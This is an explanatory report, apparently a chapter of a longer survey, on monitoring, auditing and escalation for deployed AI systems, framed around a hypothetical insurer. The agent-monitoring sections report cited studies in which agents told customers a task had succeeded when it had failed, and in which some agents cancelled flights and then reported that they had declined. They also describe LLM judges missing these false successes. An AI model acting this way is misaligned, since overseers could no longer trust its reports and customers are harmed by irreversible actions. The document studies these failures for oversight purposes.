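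D3M was erratic on small batches. On images of lymph nodes from other hospitals, it detected the harmful shift in 89% of batches of 10 and 99% of batches of 50. On heart-disease records, it detected the shift in only 69% of batches of 50, and this rate varied greatly between repetitions. A drift test based on a classifier detected it in 98%. With batches of 100 or 200, D3M matched the best methods. Nguyen and colleagues note that D3M does not yet work for a language model that classifies cases by following a prompt, because D3M needs the special last layer.

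An insurer that uses language models could instead ask several of them to decide the same claim, but models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. More accurate models also agree more when they are wrong, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), so disagreement may become a weaker sign of error as models improve.

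### Language models as judges

A judge is a language model that reads finished work and decides whether it is right. Many companies use judges to monitor agents because they can read free text and need no training on past failures.

An agent that reports success easily misleads AI models that judge its work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs in which agents served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In 616 of them, the agent failed but told the customer that it had succeeded, for example by announcing a refund that the database did not contain. Five models judged a sample of the runs under several kinds of instructions. Even with a full description of what the agent should have done, none reached an AUC above 0.65 at telling these false successes from real ones, where guessing gives 0.5. The judges treated confident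 closing words as evidence that the work was complete.

A simple classifier based on words and two-word phrases reached an AUC of 0.83 on new tasks. When each method flagged 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. This comparison exaggerates the gap because false successes made up nearly half of the judge's sample, so flagging 10% of it could have caught at most about a fifth of them. But the classifier also had a higher AUC than the judge, and AUC does not depend on the share of false successes in the sample.

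Half of the runs the classifier flagged were false alarms, and it had to learn from runs with known outcomes. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and used it on the shop's, or the reverse, the AUC fell to about 0.7. It took 50 to 100 examples of each kind from the new setting to recover most of the loss. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Sometimes a judge detects a failure but the system does not act on it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes such a case in an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 test conversations, but the automatic gate that could have stopped the agent flagged none of the conversations. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of these notes concerned the shopping cart or the confirmation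 of an order. The scoring form had only three categories (the customer's intent, the brand's voice and personalisation), and 113 of the 114 problems were recorded as faults of brand voice. The gate did not use these scores and responded only to missing replies and a few fixed tests. Its 0% detection rate therefore reflects how the company connected the judge more than what the judge could recognise.

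If the insurer knows how often a judge is wrong, it can correct for the mistakes. Let s be the share of correct decisions that the judge accepts, f the share of wrong decisions that it accepts, and q the share of all decisions that it accepts. The system's accuracy is then

accuracy = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a judge accepts 98% of an insurer's correct claim decisions and 40% of its wrong ones, and accepts 96.26% of this month's decisions. The estimated accuracy is (0.9626 − 0.40) / (0.98 − 0.40) = 0.97. But the insurer can measure the first two acceptance rates only on claims where the right decision is known. If those two rates are close together, small errors in measuring them cause large errors in the estimated accuracy.

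*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) calculates when this route needs fewer human checks than a random audit. It covers 56 pairings of a model and a judge on multiple-choice questions. Only six pairings saved human work on text questions, and none did on questions with images. Even those six savings depend on the assumptions that judging costs nothing and that examples of wrong answers are easy to obtain. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, its verdicts were right 84% of the time, yet this pairing needed four times as many human checks as a random audit. GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

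### How much detection comes from trivial cues?

Agents often take longer when they are failing, so a monitor can appear to detect failure when it is only reacting to length. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) measured how well such cues predict failure, using 660 runs of an agent serving simulated airline and shop customers, of which only 64 succeeded. Their own monitor measured how far the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes before each action, differed from those in successful runs.

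| Signal | AUC for detecting failed runs |
|---|---|
| Internal activations | 0.79 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Difference of the text from successful runs | 0.55 |
| Language model as judge | 0.43 |

Counting steps detected failures nearly as well as reading the activations, though it requires no understanding of the run. After the researchers removed the effect of transcript length, the AUC for activations fell to 0.68. In a further test limited to failures without tool errors, the AUC was 0.62. The judge, a fairly small model from Mistral, called 99% of the runs failures and ranked them no better than chance.

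Some monitors also try to identify the step at which a run went wrong, and here trivial rules did even better. On three sets of runs, a rule that always picked the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. In most of these runs the agent had given up, and by convention the researchers had labelled the point of giving up as the decisive step. They also replayed 596 failures to find the action after which success was no longer possible, and only 66 had one. On failures with such a confirmed step, the last-step rule was little better than guessing. Naagarajan and Streif therefore want researchers to report how much a monitor improves on the best trivial rule. No method they tested improved on it for the runs where agents mostly gave up, though several published systems clearly beat the trivial rules on other data.

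The activation monitor also produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. At a setting that flags 10% of good runs, only 25% of flagged runs would be actual failures if 5% of all runs failed, and 6% if 1% failed. The researchers conclude that the monitor should rank runs for people to review, not replace the review. The monitor also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which customers of a closed model do not have.

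### Step-by-step monitors, exact checks and repair

Without that access, a monitor can still follow what an agent does. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built one that takes about a fifth of a millisecond per step and learns only from healthy runs. It predicts what the next step will look like from earlier text, actions, errors and response times. It then keeps a running total S of how surprising the steps have been:

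Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ)

Here zₜ is the surprise at step t, measured against healthy runs, and κ is an allowance for normal variation. An alarm goes off when S passes a threshold, so several slightly odd steps can trigger it even if no single step would.

Dubey tested the monitors on 2,823 runs, many with deliberately inserted faults. The monitors detected 48% to 100% of cases in which an agent was stuck in a loop, across nine sets of runs. They detected 0% to 20% of cases in which an agent had received the wrong document, since the agent behaves normally and only the content is wrong. A monitor calibrated on one model and used on another did no better than chance and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on the new model, its AUC was 0.89. An organisation would presumably have to recalibrate its monitor whenever it changed its model.

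The results were much weaker for natural failures. Of 30 runs without inserted faults, 11 failed. In seven of these, the agent stopped without giving an answer. In three it invented a number, and in one it mixed in unsupported material. The monitors caught one of the three invented numbers. Even after Dubey recalibrated them for the greater randomness of these runs, they raised false alarms on 36% of the healthy ones. Eleven failures are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably, but this many false alarms would make the monitors impractical. A five-line program that checked whether the final answer was missing found all seven aborted runs.

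This led Dubey to write more exact checks. One recalculates the agent's stated total from the figures its tools returned, and another confirms that the agent made every request the task required. Together they caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms on 63 good runs. On the same runs, the statistical monitor caught 54% of failures and wrongly flagged 17% of good runs. Dubey had designed the checks after studying these failures, so a fairer test is on 120 later runs, where the unchanged checks caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms.

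An exact check can also start a repair. Dubey returned each flagged run to the point where the agent had last gathered information, told the agent which check had failed, and let it continue. This fixed 45% of 55 failed runs, while rerunning the last part without this message fixed 16%. Over all 120 runs, the success rate rose from 52% to 73%, and the repair broke no correct runs. Adding the recalculated figures to the message fixed only 36%, so the gain did not come from giving the agent the answer.

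These checks work only on tasks that have a total to recalculate and a known list of required requests. An insurer could use them to confirm that a payment equals the covered bills minus the deductible. But if a tool returns a plausible but wrong price, the total still adds up and the check passes. Dubey accepts that such an error can't be detected without an outside source for the price.

### Monitors also fail silently

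A monitor is another program that can break. In the earlier study of a personal assistant's silent failures, Wu warned that a judge can fail in all the ways the system it judges does. Wu (2026) tested this in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* by building an automatic observer to take over some of the reading that had revealed most of the assistant's faults.

The observer runs once a day. Five fixed rules search the assistant's output for signs of past incidents, such as error codes inside a news digest or the same filler sentence repeated three times. If a rule fires, a language model judges the text and must quote its evidence word for word. A program discards any quotation that does not appear in the original.

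In tests, the fixed rules caught all six examples of known problems and flagged none of the four sound texts. But they missed all four examples of new problems, such as an invented conference acceptance, which contains no telltale phrase. Sixteen of the assistant's 24 recorded incidents left nothing in its output for an observer to read, for example because a program had stopped running.

Wu fixed the rules for judging the observer before looking at the results, so that the builders could not reinterpret the results later. The observer flagged nothing in its first 26 days, when it could not send alerts, or in the next 12 recorded days, when it could. Precision is undefined when there are no flags, so Wu reports it as undefined rather than counting the lack of flags as a success.

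The observer had ten silent failures of its own. It examined three disabled jobs for five days because it was looking for its job list in the wrong place. It reported that an intact document was cut off, when it had read only the first 2,000 characters. For about two months, its own automatic tests added made-up failures to its real records. On the day it was given the power to affect quality scores, it reported doing so, but the scores did not change. The observer's normal operation alone revealed none of the ten. People found them by tracing data, inspecting code and reading its reports sceptically.

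Like the earlier study, this one covers a single assistant whose operators assessed their own work, but its practical lesson is still persuasive. Wu disabled each rule in turn and confirmed that the problem it was meant to catch then got through. Other operators can test a monitor similarly by occasionally inserting a known fault and checking that the alarm reaches a person.

### Auditing a random sample

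In an audit, people establish the ground truth for some of the cases and compare it with the system's decisions. If they choose the cases at random, no assumption about confidence, drift or disagreement is necessary. The number they need follows from the usual formula for a 95% margin of error e around an expected error rate p:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

Estimating an error rate of 3% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, requires checking n = 3.84 × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.005², or about 4,470 claims. At 15 minutes per claim, this would take about seven people a month.

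Even this large sample contains only about 224 of the unusual claims that make up 5% of the insurer's traffic. If the system gets 31.5% of these wrong, as in the earlier example, the margin of error for this slice is about 6 points. Stratified sampling solves the problem by drawing a separate random sample from each slice. The insurer could audit 3,000 ordinary and 1,470 unusual claims, which narrows the margin for unusual claims to about 2.4 points. To get the overall error rate, it weights each slice by its true share of traffic:

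overall error rate = 0.95 × (error rate on ordinary claims) + 0.05 × (error rate on unusual claims)

The margin for the overall rate also narrows slightly, from 0.5 to about 0.43 points, because the extra checks go where errors are common and the results vary most. Without the weights, the unusual claims would count for a third of the total, and the insurer would greatly overestimate its error rate.

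When nobody knows which slices matter, reviewers can group cases by the system's confidence. Choi and colleagues found that models were often badly overconfident but that their more confident answers were still right more often. That is enough for stratified sampling, because people estimate each group's accuracy by checking a random sample of its answers. With 200 human checks, giving every group the same number of checks gave a typical error of 4.6 percentage points in estimated accuracy. Dividing the checks in proportion to group size reduced the error to 2.5 points, because most answers fell into a few large groups.

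Audits can also use monitors. Prediction-powered methods take an automatic estimate for all cases and correct it with a small sample that people have checked. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this approach to deployed systems, and tests whether a model's risk has risen too far rather than whether its data have changed.

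Audits are slow, and reviewers may miss errors. Spread over a month, 4,470 audits come to about 149 a day, which normally reveal four or five errors. If a fault doubled the error rate for one day, the auditors would expect to find about nine. Chance alone produces nine or more about once a month, so the auditors could not tell from one day's results whether a fault had occurred.

### When is an audit necessary?

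A monitor can act alone when it checks an exact rule and a false alarm does little harm. The insurer could automatically hold back a payment that does not match the bills, or repeat a request that returned no answer. It can also have monitors search daily for known faults. A sudden jump in disagreement or low confidence is a good reason to investigate at once, before an audit could confirm a problem, but it does not measure how many decisions are wrong.

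To get that number, the insurer needs the right answers for a random sample of cases. It also needs right answers to find out whether errors are concentrated in one group of cases, or whether a change in the policies has made old decisions wrong. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. If the data can change in any way, new cases without answers can be used to detect that the inputs have changed, but not to guarantee a model's performance on each class of case.

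An audit is also the only way to establish how well the monitor works. In the first example, the monitor misses 600 errors a month among the 92,750 claims it does not flag. Reviewers who see only flagged claims can calculate its precision but cannot learn that it misses a fifth of the errors. In a random sample of 1,000 unflagged claims, they would find about six errors, which is enough to estimate roughly how many the monitor misses and might give them a first look at a kind of failure it was not built to detect.

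## When should a system pass a case to a person?

Monitors and audits mostly find errors after the system has decided. The insurer can prevent some errors through escalation, passing doubtful claims to a reviewer before any letter goes out. The system's coverage is the share of claims it decides without escalation. Reviewing all 100,000 claims a month would defeat the purpose of having a system, so the insurer has to choose which ones to escalate.

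### The cost of a review and the cost of an error

Suppose a review costs r and a wrong decision costs c. For a particular claim, the system has a probability p of being wrong and the reviewer has a probability e. If the system decides, the expected cost is pc. If a reviewer decides, the insurer pays r and still bears the cost of the reviewer's mistakes, ec. Escalation is cheaper when

pc > r + ec, which means p > r/c + e

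If a review costs r = $10, an error costs c = $200 and the reviewer's error rate is e = 2%, the threshold is r/c + e = 5% + 2% = 7%. A claim with a 10% chance of error costs $20 on average if the system decides it and $14 if a reviewer does, so the insurer should escalate it. At a 4% chance of error, the system's decision costs $8 on average, so the insurer should let it stand.

The rule goes back to Chow, who in 1970 analysed when an automatic classifier should refuse to classify an item. Chow gave each refusal a fixed cost and left out the errors of whoever handles the item next. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) makes the same simplification for language models. It has a system act when its probability of being right is at least 1 − r/c, which is 95% here. Including the reviewer's errors lowers the threshold to 93%.

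Different claims need different thresholds, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a separate cost for each case. If a mistake costs $50, the threshold rises to 22%. If it costs $5,000, the threshold falls to 2.2%. The threshold never falls below 2%, however expensive the mistake, because at 2% the system is no more likely to be wrong than the reviewer.

Estimating c is harder than the arithmetic. The estimate should include the harm to a patient who goes without treatment, and an insurer that counts only its own expenses will escalate too few denials. Likewise, r should account for the claimant's wait.

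### The risk-coverage curve

To compare thresholds, engineers sort cases with known answers by the system's confidence. They then calculate the error rate for the most confident 10%, 20% and so on, up to all cases. Plotting this error rate against coverage, the share of cases included, gives a risk-coverage curve. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) provides three points on such a curve for 100 answers from a language model. The study scored confidence in each answer using signs such as how far repeated attempts agreed.

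| Answers kept | Right | Error rate among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 62 | 38% |
| 75 most confident | 53 | 29% |
| 50 most confident | 47 | 6% |

Someone who can accept a 6% error rate could keep half of these answers and send the rest to a person. The score was much less useful within the half sent to a person, where 6 of the 25 answers in the middle group were right, compared with 9 of the 25 least confident. The study used the same 100 answers to build and assess the score, so the curve needs to be confirmed on new data.

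The curve shows the available combinations of coverage and error, and the cost rule determines which one to use. At the insurer's 7% threshold, the system decides only claims where its chance of error is at most 7%. Its average error rate on these claims is lower, since most have a much smaller chance of error.

A single confidence threshold can send some groups' cases to a person more often than others'. Research cited in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that under one threshold, requests in English were accepted more often than requests in other languages. English requests were still accepted more often when each language had its own threshold, set to give the same error rate. If an insurer used such a system, claimants whose paperwork was not in English would have to wait for a reviewer more often.

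### When confidence does not match the real error rate

The insurer doesn't know p and has only the system's confidence, which may be wrong. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed the probabilities were known, and cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. Suppose the system reports a 3% chance of error on a group of claims where the true chance is 10%. The insurer leaves them all to the system, and errors cost it an average of $20 per claim, when reviewing them would have cost $14 each.

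The estimates do not have to be exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls. If the system's confidence scores rank claims in roughly the right order, the insurer can find a good cut-off even when the scores are badly inflated.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found this kind of confidence in a leading model. They asked it to estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open problems in mathematics, and then to try. Its estimates averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it resolved only nine problems (10%). The estimates were still useful for choosing which problems to try first, because a problem it resolved had a 71% chance of having a higher estimate than one it didn't. The insurer should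 therefore set its threshold by checking results on claims with known answers.

### What conformal risk control guarantees

A sample of checked claims is subject to chance, and a threshold that worked on it may let through more errors later. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) describes a way to allow for this. If the insurer wants at most 1% of all claims to be ones that the system decides alone and gets wrong, it could proceed as follows:

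1. Collect 999 recent claims with known right answers that played no part in building the system.
2. For each possible confidence threshold, count the claims that the system would decide alone and get wrong. Call this number k.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which (k + 1)/1,000 is at most 1%, so that k is at most 9.

The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the system also gets the next claim wrong. The method guarantees at most a 1% chance that the system decides the next claim alone and gets it wrong. It also works with other measures of loss, provided the loss has an upper limit and never rises when the threshold becomes stricter.

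The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the 999 old claims and the new one were equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new claim is then no more likely to be an error than any of the others. Distribution shift, such as the earlier change in physiotherapy cover, breaks this assumption, so the 1% limit may not hold. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that are not exchangeable.

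Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that this average is over possible sets of old claims as well as new cases, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that lets through more than 1%. The guarantee also applies to all claims taken together, so errors can still be concentrated in the unusual ones.

The guarantee is also easy to misread. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes the chance of releasing a wrong answer from the error rate among released answers. If the insurer's system decides half of the claims and makes errors on 1% of all claims, it is wrong on 2% of the claims it decides. Some methods limit this second rate directly. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a language model grades answers, and a threshold set using human-labelled examples keeps the error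 rate among its verdicts below a chosen level with high confidence. When the model is uncertain, it searches the web, and if the search does not help, it flags the answer for human review.

### Learning to defer

So far the reviewer has had the same 2% error rate on every claim, but people find some claims harder than others. Suppose the system has a 12% chance of error on each of two claims. One contains a handwritten note, which a reviewer would misread 3% of the time. The other depends on a faulty database entry, which would mislead a reviewer 11% of the time. With r/c still at 5%, the threshold is 8% for the first claim and 16% for the second. The insurer should escalate only the first, although the system is equally likely to be wrong on both.

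Learning to defer builds this comparison into training. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) jointly train a classifier, which decides cases, and a "rejector", which chooses whether the classifier or the expert should decide each one. Both learn from past cases that include the expert's own decisions. The classifier can then concentrate on cases where the expert is weak, since the expert will handle many of the others. The main mathematical problem was to find a training objective that is practical to optimise and that, with enough data, leads to the best division of work. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their objective has this property.

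According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Madras and colleagues introduced the problem, and later researchers extended it to several experts. An insurer could use such a method to choose between a nurse and a billing specialist. The insurer would first need many past claims with both the reviewer's decision and the right answer, and would have to keep collecting them because reviewers leave and their replacements may have different strengths.

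### Why language models guess

A language model can in principle pass a case to a person by answering "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that common tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. In nine of the ten popular tests they examined, "I don't know" earned no credit. Developers choose and adjust models partly by these scores, so they tend to end up with models that guess.

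OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a company article about this research, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and state this in the instructions. A model with probability p of being right then gains p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) points on average by answering. This is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model should follow Chow's rule and answer only above that threshold. With t = 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, and the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

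In a follow-up study, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried a simple way to reduce errors. A model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. When the instructions stated a scoring rule equivalent to a one-point penalty for errors, the same method raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55.

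### Do models respond to the cost of an error?

The same study tested whether four leading models followed a stated scoring rule on 4,326 questions. The models abstained more often as the penalty for errors rose, but not often enough. At penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, so a program that never answered would have scored higher.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models responded even less to penalties. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, they varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, yet the models almost never abstained. The researchers then replaced the models' own choices with a rule that accepted an answer only when the model's stated confidence was high enough to justify risking the penalty. On a very hard exam with penalties of at least 10,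 this raised GPT-5-mini's average score, rescaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. The scores of all ten models rose but stayed below zero, which suggests that their stated confidence was useful but still too high.

A model can abstain often without following the threshold it was given. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. With a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% with that line in place should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. The models had reacted to the wording rather than the number. A threshold applied from outside the model did better when Moon set it on the same kind of questions. When Moon set it on one collection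 of questions and used it on another, it did worse than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 75%.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju studied escalation in tasks closer to the insurer's. Eight models predicted recorded human decisions and behaviour, such as whether a lender would approve a loan or a guest would cancel a hotel booking. Each model received a hint with a stated accuracy, made a prediction, and then chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate. From these choices, the researchers estimated the hint accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, both from the same company. For two other models the estimate was above 100%, which means they would usually escalate even with a perfectly reliable hint. An insurer that changed only its model could therefore give its reviewers far more or far less work.

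In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests, telling Qwen3.5-9B that a wrong answer was four times as bad as an escalation raised its share of correct escalation choices only from 62% to 64%. Adding extended reasoning raised it to 79%. Training the model to write out the calculation comparing the two options raised it to almost 100%, even on a kind of task that wasn't in the training. But the model had been given a hint containing the accuracy figure that the calculation needs. Without the hint, the trained model made up a figure, and its share of correct choices fell to about 84%.

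Training can also make abstention itself more selective. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a small model on hard mathematics problems with different penalties for wrong answers:

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 89% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34% |

The penalty of one nearly halved the errors but lost about one right answer in a hundred. The penalty of ten removed a few more errors but lost about a quarter of all right answers, which is worthwhile only if errors are very harmful. A single model was trained to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated, but it responded only weakly, so for now an organisation may need to train a separate model for each level of risk.

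### Agents that should stop or ask

An agent has to recognise a problem before it takes a step it cannot undo. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and refuse or ask in the other, for example because two records contradict each other. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

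The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, each of which matched a task the model should do with one it should leave alone. On average, the models succeeded on 81% of the tasks where they should act and 59% of those where they should not. A model that could do a task was no more likely to recognise when it should leave the matching task alone. Models passed 28% of pairs involving conflicting evidence, the hardest category, and 67% of those involving missing tools, the easiest. When the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of failures came after the agent had received the information that should have made it stop.

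In one study, some AI agents cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have abstained, agents took the action and then reported that they had declined. Agents were no more careful when a task would change records than when it only asked for a report. An operator should therefore not rely on an agent's judgement for irreversible actions, and can require a person's approval before any cancellation or large payment. The study's tasks were generated by AI, but three human reviewers each judged at least 94% of a sample to be well designed. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

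Asking a useful question is harder still. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five pieces of information from each of 300 programming and database tasks. One database task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor racing without defining "quick". Agents could question a simulated colleague, which answered only questions about the missing information. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three tries when it was given all the information, but only 39% when it had to ask for what was missing. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 86% to 17%.

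These falls are large partly because an agent had to fill every gap to complete a task. Claude found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, which was often not enough because those tasks averaged nearly four gaps each. The agents also wasted questions, and only 54% of Claude's concerned a real gap. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with rewards for relevant questions, and it got better at both asking questions and solving tasks, including in the field it had not been trained on.

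### How many cases can the reviewers take?

The cost rule assumes that a reviewer is available. Suppose the insurer has 12 reviewers who can each handle 800 claims a month, 9,600 in total. If the system escalates 8% of 100,000 monthly claims, the reviewers receive 8,000 and have time to spare. If it escalates 12%, they receive 12,000, and the backlog grows by 2,400 every month. After six months, the backlog is 14,400 claims, and a new claim waits about six weeks for review. For a cancer patient who needs a scan, that delay may do as much harm as a mistaken denial.

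Spare capacity also determines how fast the insurer recovers from a bad month. If the rate returns to 8% after one month at 12%, the insurer can handle 1,600 extra claims a month, so clearing the backlog takes six weeks. Requests can also arrive all at once, as they did for the robotaxi company Waymo during a power cut in San Francisco.

The insurer could hire three more reviewers, just enough to cover 12,000 claims. Otherwise it has to raise the threshold. Suppose 12,000 claims have an error chance above 7%, but only 9,600 are above 9%. Raising the threshold to 9% would fit the available staff, and the insurer would lose little on the claims it no longer reviews. For a claim with an 8% error chance, the system's decision costs $16 on average and a review costs $14. If some mistakes cost more than others, the insurer should rank claims by the expected saving from a review, (p − e)c, so that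 an urgent scan comes before a small bill with the same chance of error.

A stronger model could review some of the doubtful claims first. Mohamadi and colleagues passed each mathematics problem through a series of models, starting with the most cautious and moving on whenever one abstained. This method reached 90% accuracy with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) analyses a similar arrangement mathematically and finds that its success depends on how well the first model's confidence matches its actual chance of being right. Because models often make the same mistakes, a second model's agreement is weaker evidence than a competent human reviewer's.

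### What a falling escalation rate can mean

Suppose the insurer's escalation rate drops from 8% to 5% after an update. The reviewers have less work, and managers may conclude that the system has improved. It may instead have stopped recognising hard cases. The table compares these possibilities, counting the decisions that the system got wrong or would have got wrong without a reviewer:

| | Before | After: better system | After: overconfident system |
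|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated claims | 8,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Errors among escalated claims | 1,800 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Errors among claims the system decides alone | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,900 |

The reviewers would hardly notice the difference, because the proposed decision is wrong for 20% of the escalated claims with one system and 22% with the other. The extra errors are in the claims they never see. A random audit of 2,000 of those claims would find about 21 errors with the better system and about 40 with the overconfident one.

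A system can become more accurate and still escalate too rarely. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju turned on extended reasoning for Qwen3.5-9B without stating the cost of errors, its predictions became more accurate and it escalated less. But it acted on its own too often, and its escalation choices were no better than before. The escalation rate can also fall because fewer unusual claims arrive, or because someone raised the threshold to clear a backlog. The insurer should therefore record such changes alongside the rate.

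Some errors never reach a reviewer because the system is confident about them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gave GPT-6 Luna multiple-choice questions about court rulings and removed the right answer from some of them. On those questions, the model still chose one of the remaining answers 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. A confidence threshold of 90% prevented many of these mistakes, but the researchers needed questions with known answers to set it, and it did not catch wrong answers given with higher confidence.

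The clinic that the insurer's system matches to the wrong database entry is a similar case. If the system reports a 1% chance of error on the clinic's claims, those claims will never reach a person under a 7% threshold. Lowering the threshold below 1% would catch them, but would escalate far more claims than 12 reviewers can handle. Random audits can find such errors and show whether the threshold still fits the system's real error rate.

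## How many of a system's errors do human reviewers catch?

A reviewer can still decide a flagged claim wrongly. In the earlier example, a monitor flags 2,400 of the insurer's 3,000 wrong decisions in a month. If reviewers correct 60% of those, they fix 1,440 and leave 960 uncorrected. The monitor misses another 600, so 1,560 errors remain, just over half of the total.

If there are N errors, the monitor flags a share d of them, and reviewers correct a share c of the flagged ones, then

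errors remaining = N(1 − d × c)

A perfect monitor with the same reviewers would leave 1,200 errors, while the existing monitor with reviewers who corrected 80% of the errors they saw would leave 1,080. The formula leaves out errors that reviewers introduce. Reviewers also see 4,850 correct decisions, and if they wrongly reverse 2% of these, they create 97 new errors.

The insurer can't work out c from its reviewers' accuracy on their own, because a reviewer who gets 2% of claims wrong alone may do much worse after seeing the system's wrong answer.

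### Wrong suggestions mislead experts too

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should have rejected it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of this bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) on a standard scale. With each image they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. The researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

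| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But the table compares wrong suggestions with correct ones, not with no suggestion, so part of each gap may exist because the correct suggestions helped. A simulation with 27 readers also can't predict the error rate in a particular hospital.

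*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes another experiment, in which 223 health professionals made simulated diagnoses. Incorrect AI advice made them much less accurate than they were unaided. The review also reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to check. This would be a problem for the insurer, because the claims that most need a reviewer are often the hardest to verify.

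Warning reviewers that a system is unreliable may not be enough to make them catch its errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after such a warning.

Experience gave more protection in a 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers checked brain scans from 20 cases for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI markings and once without. False alarms among the markings reduced the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23%. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, which is too few to establish that experts are immune.

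### Checking the work of language models

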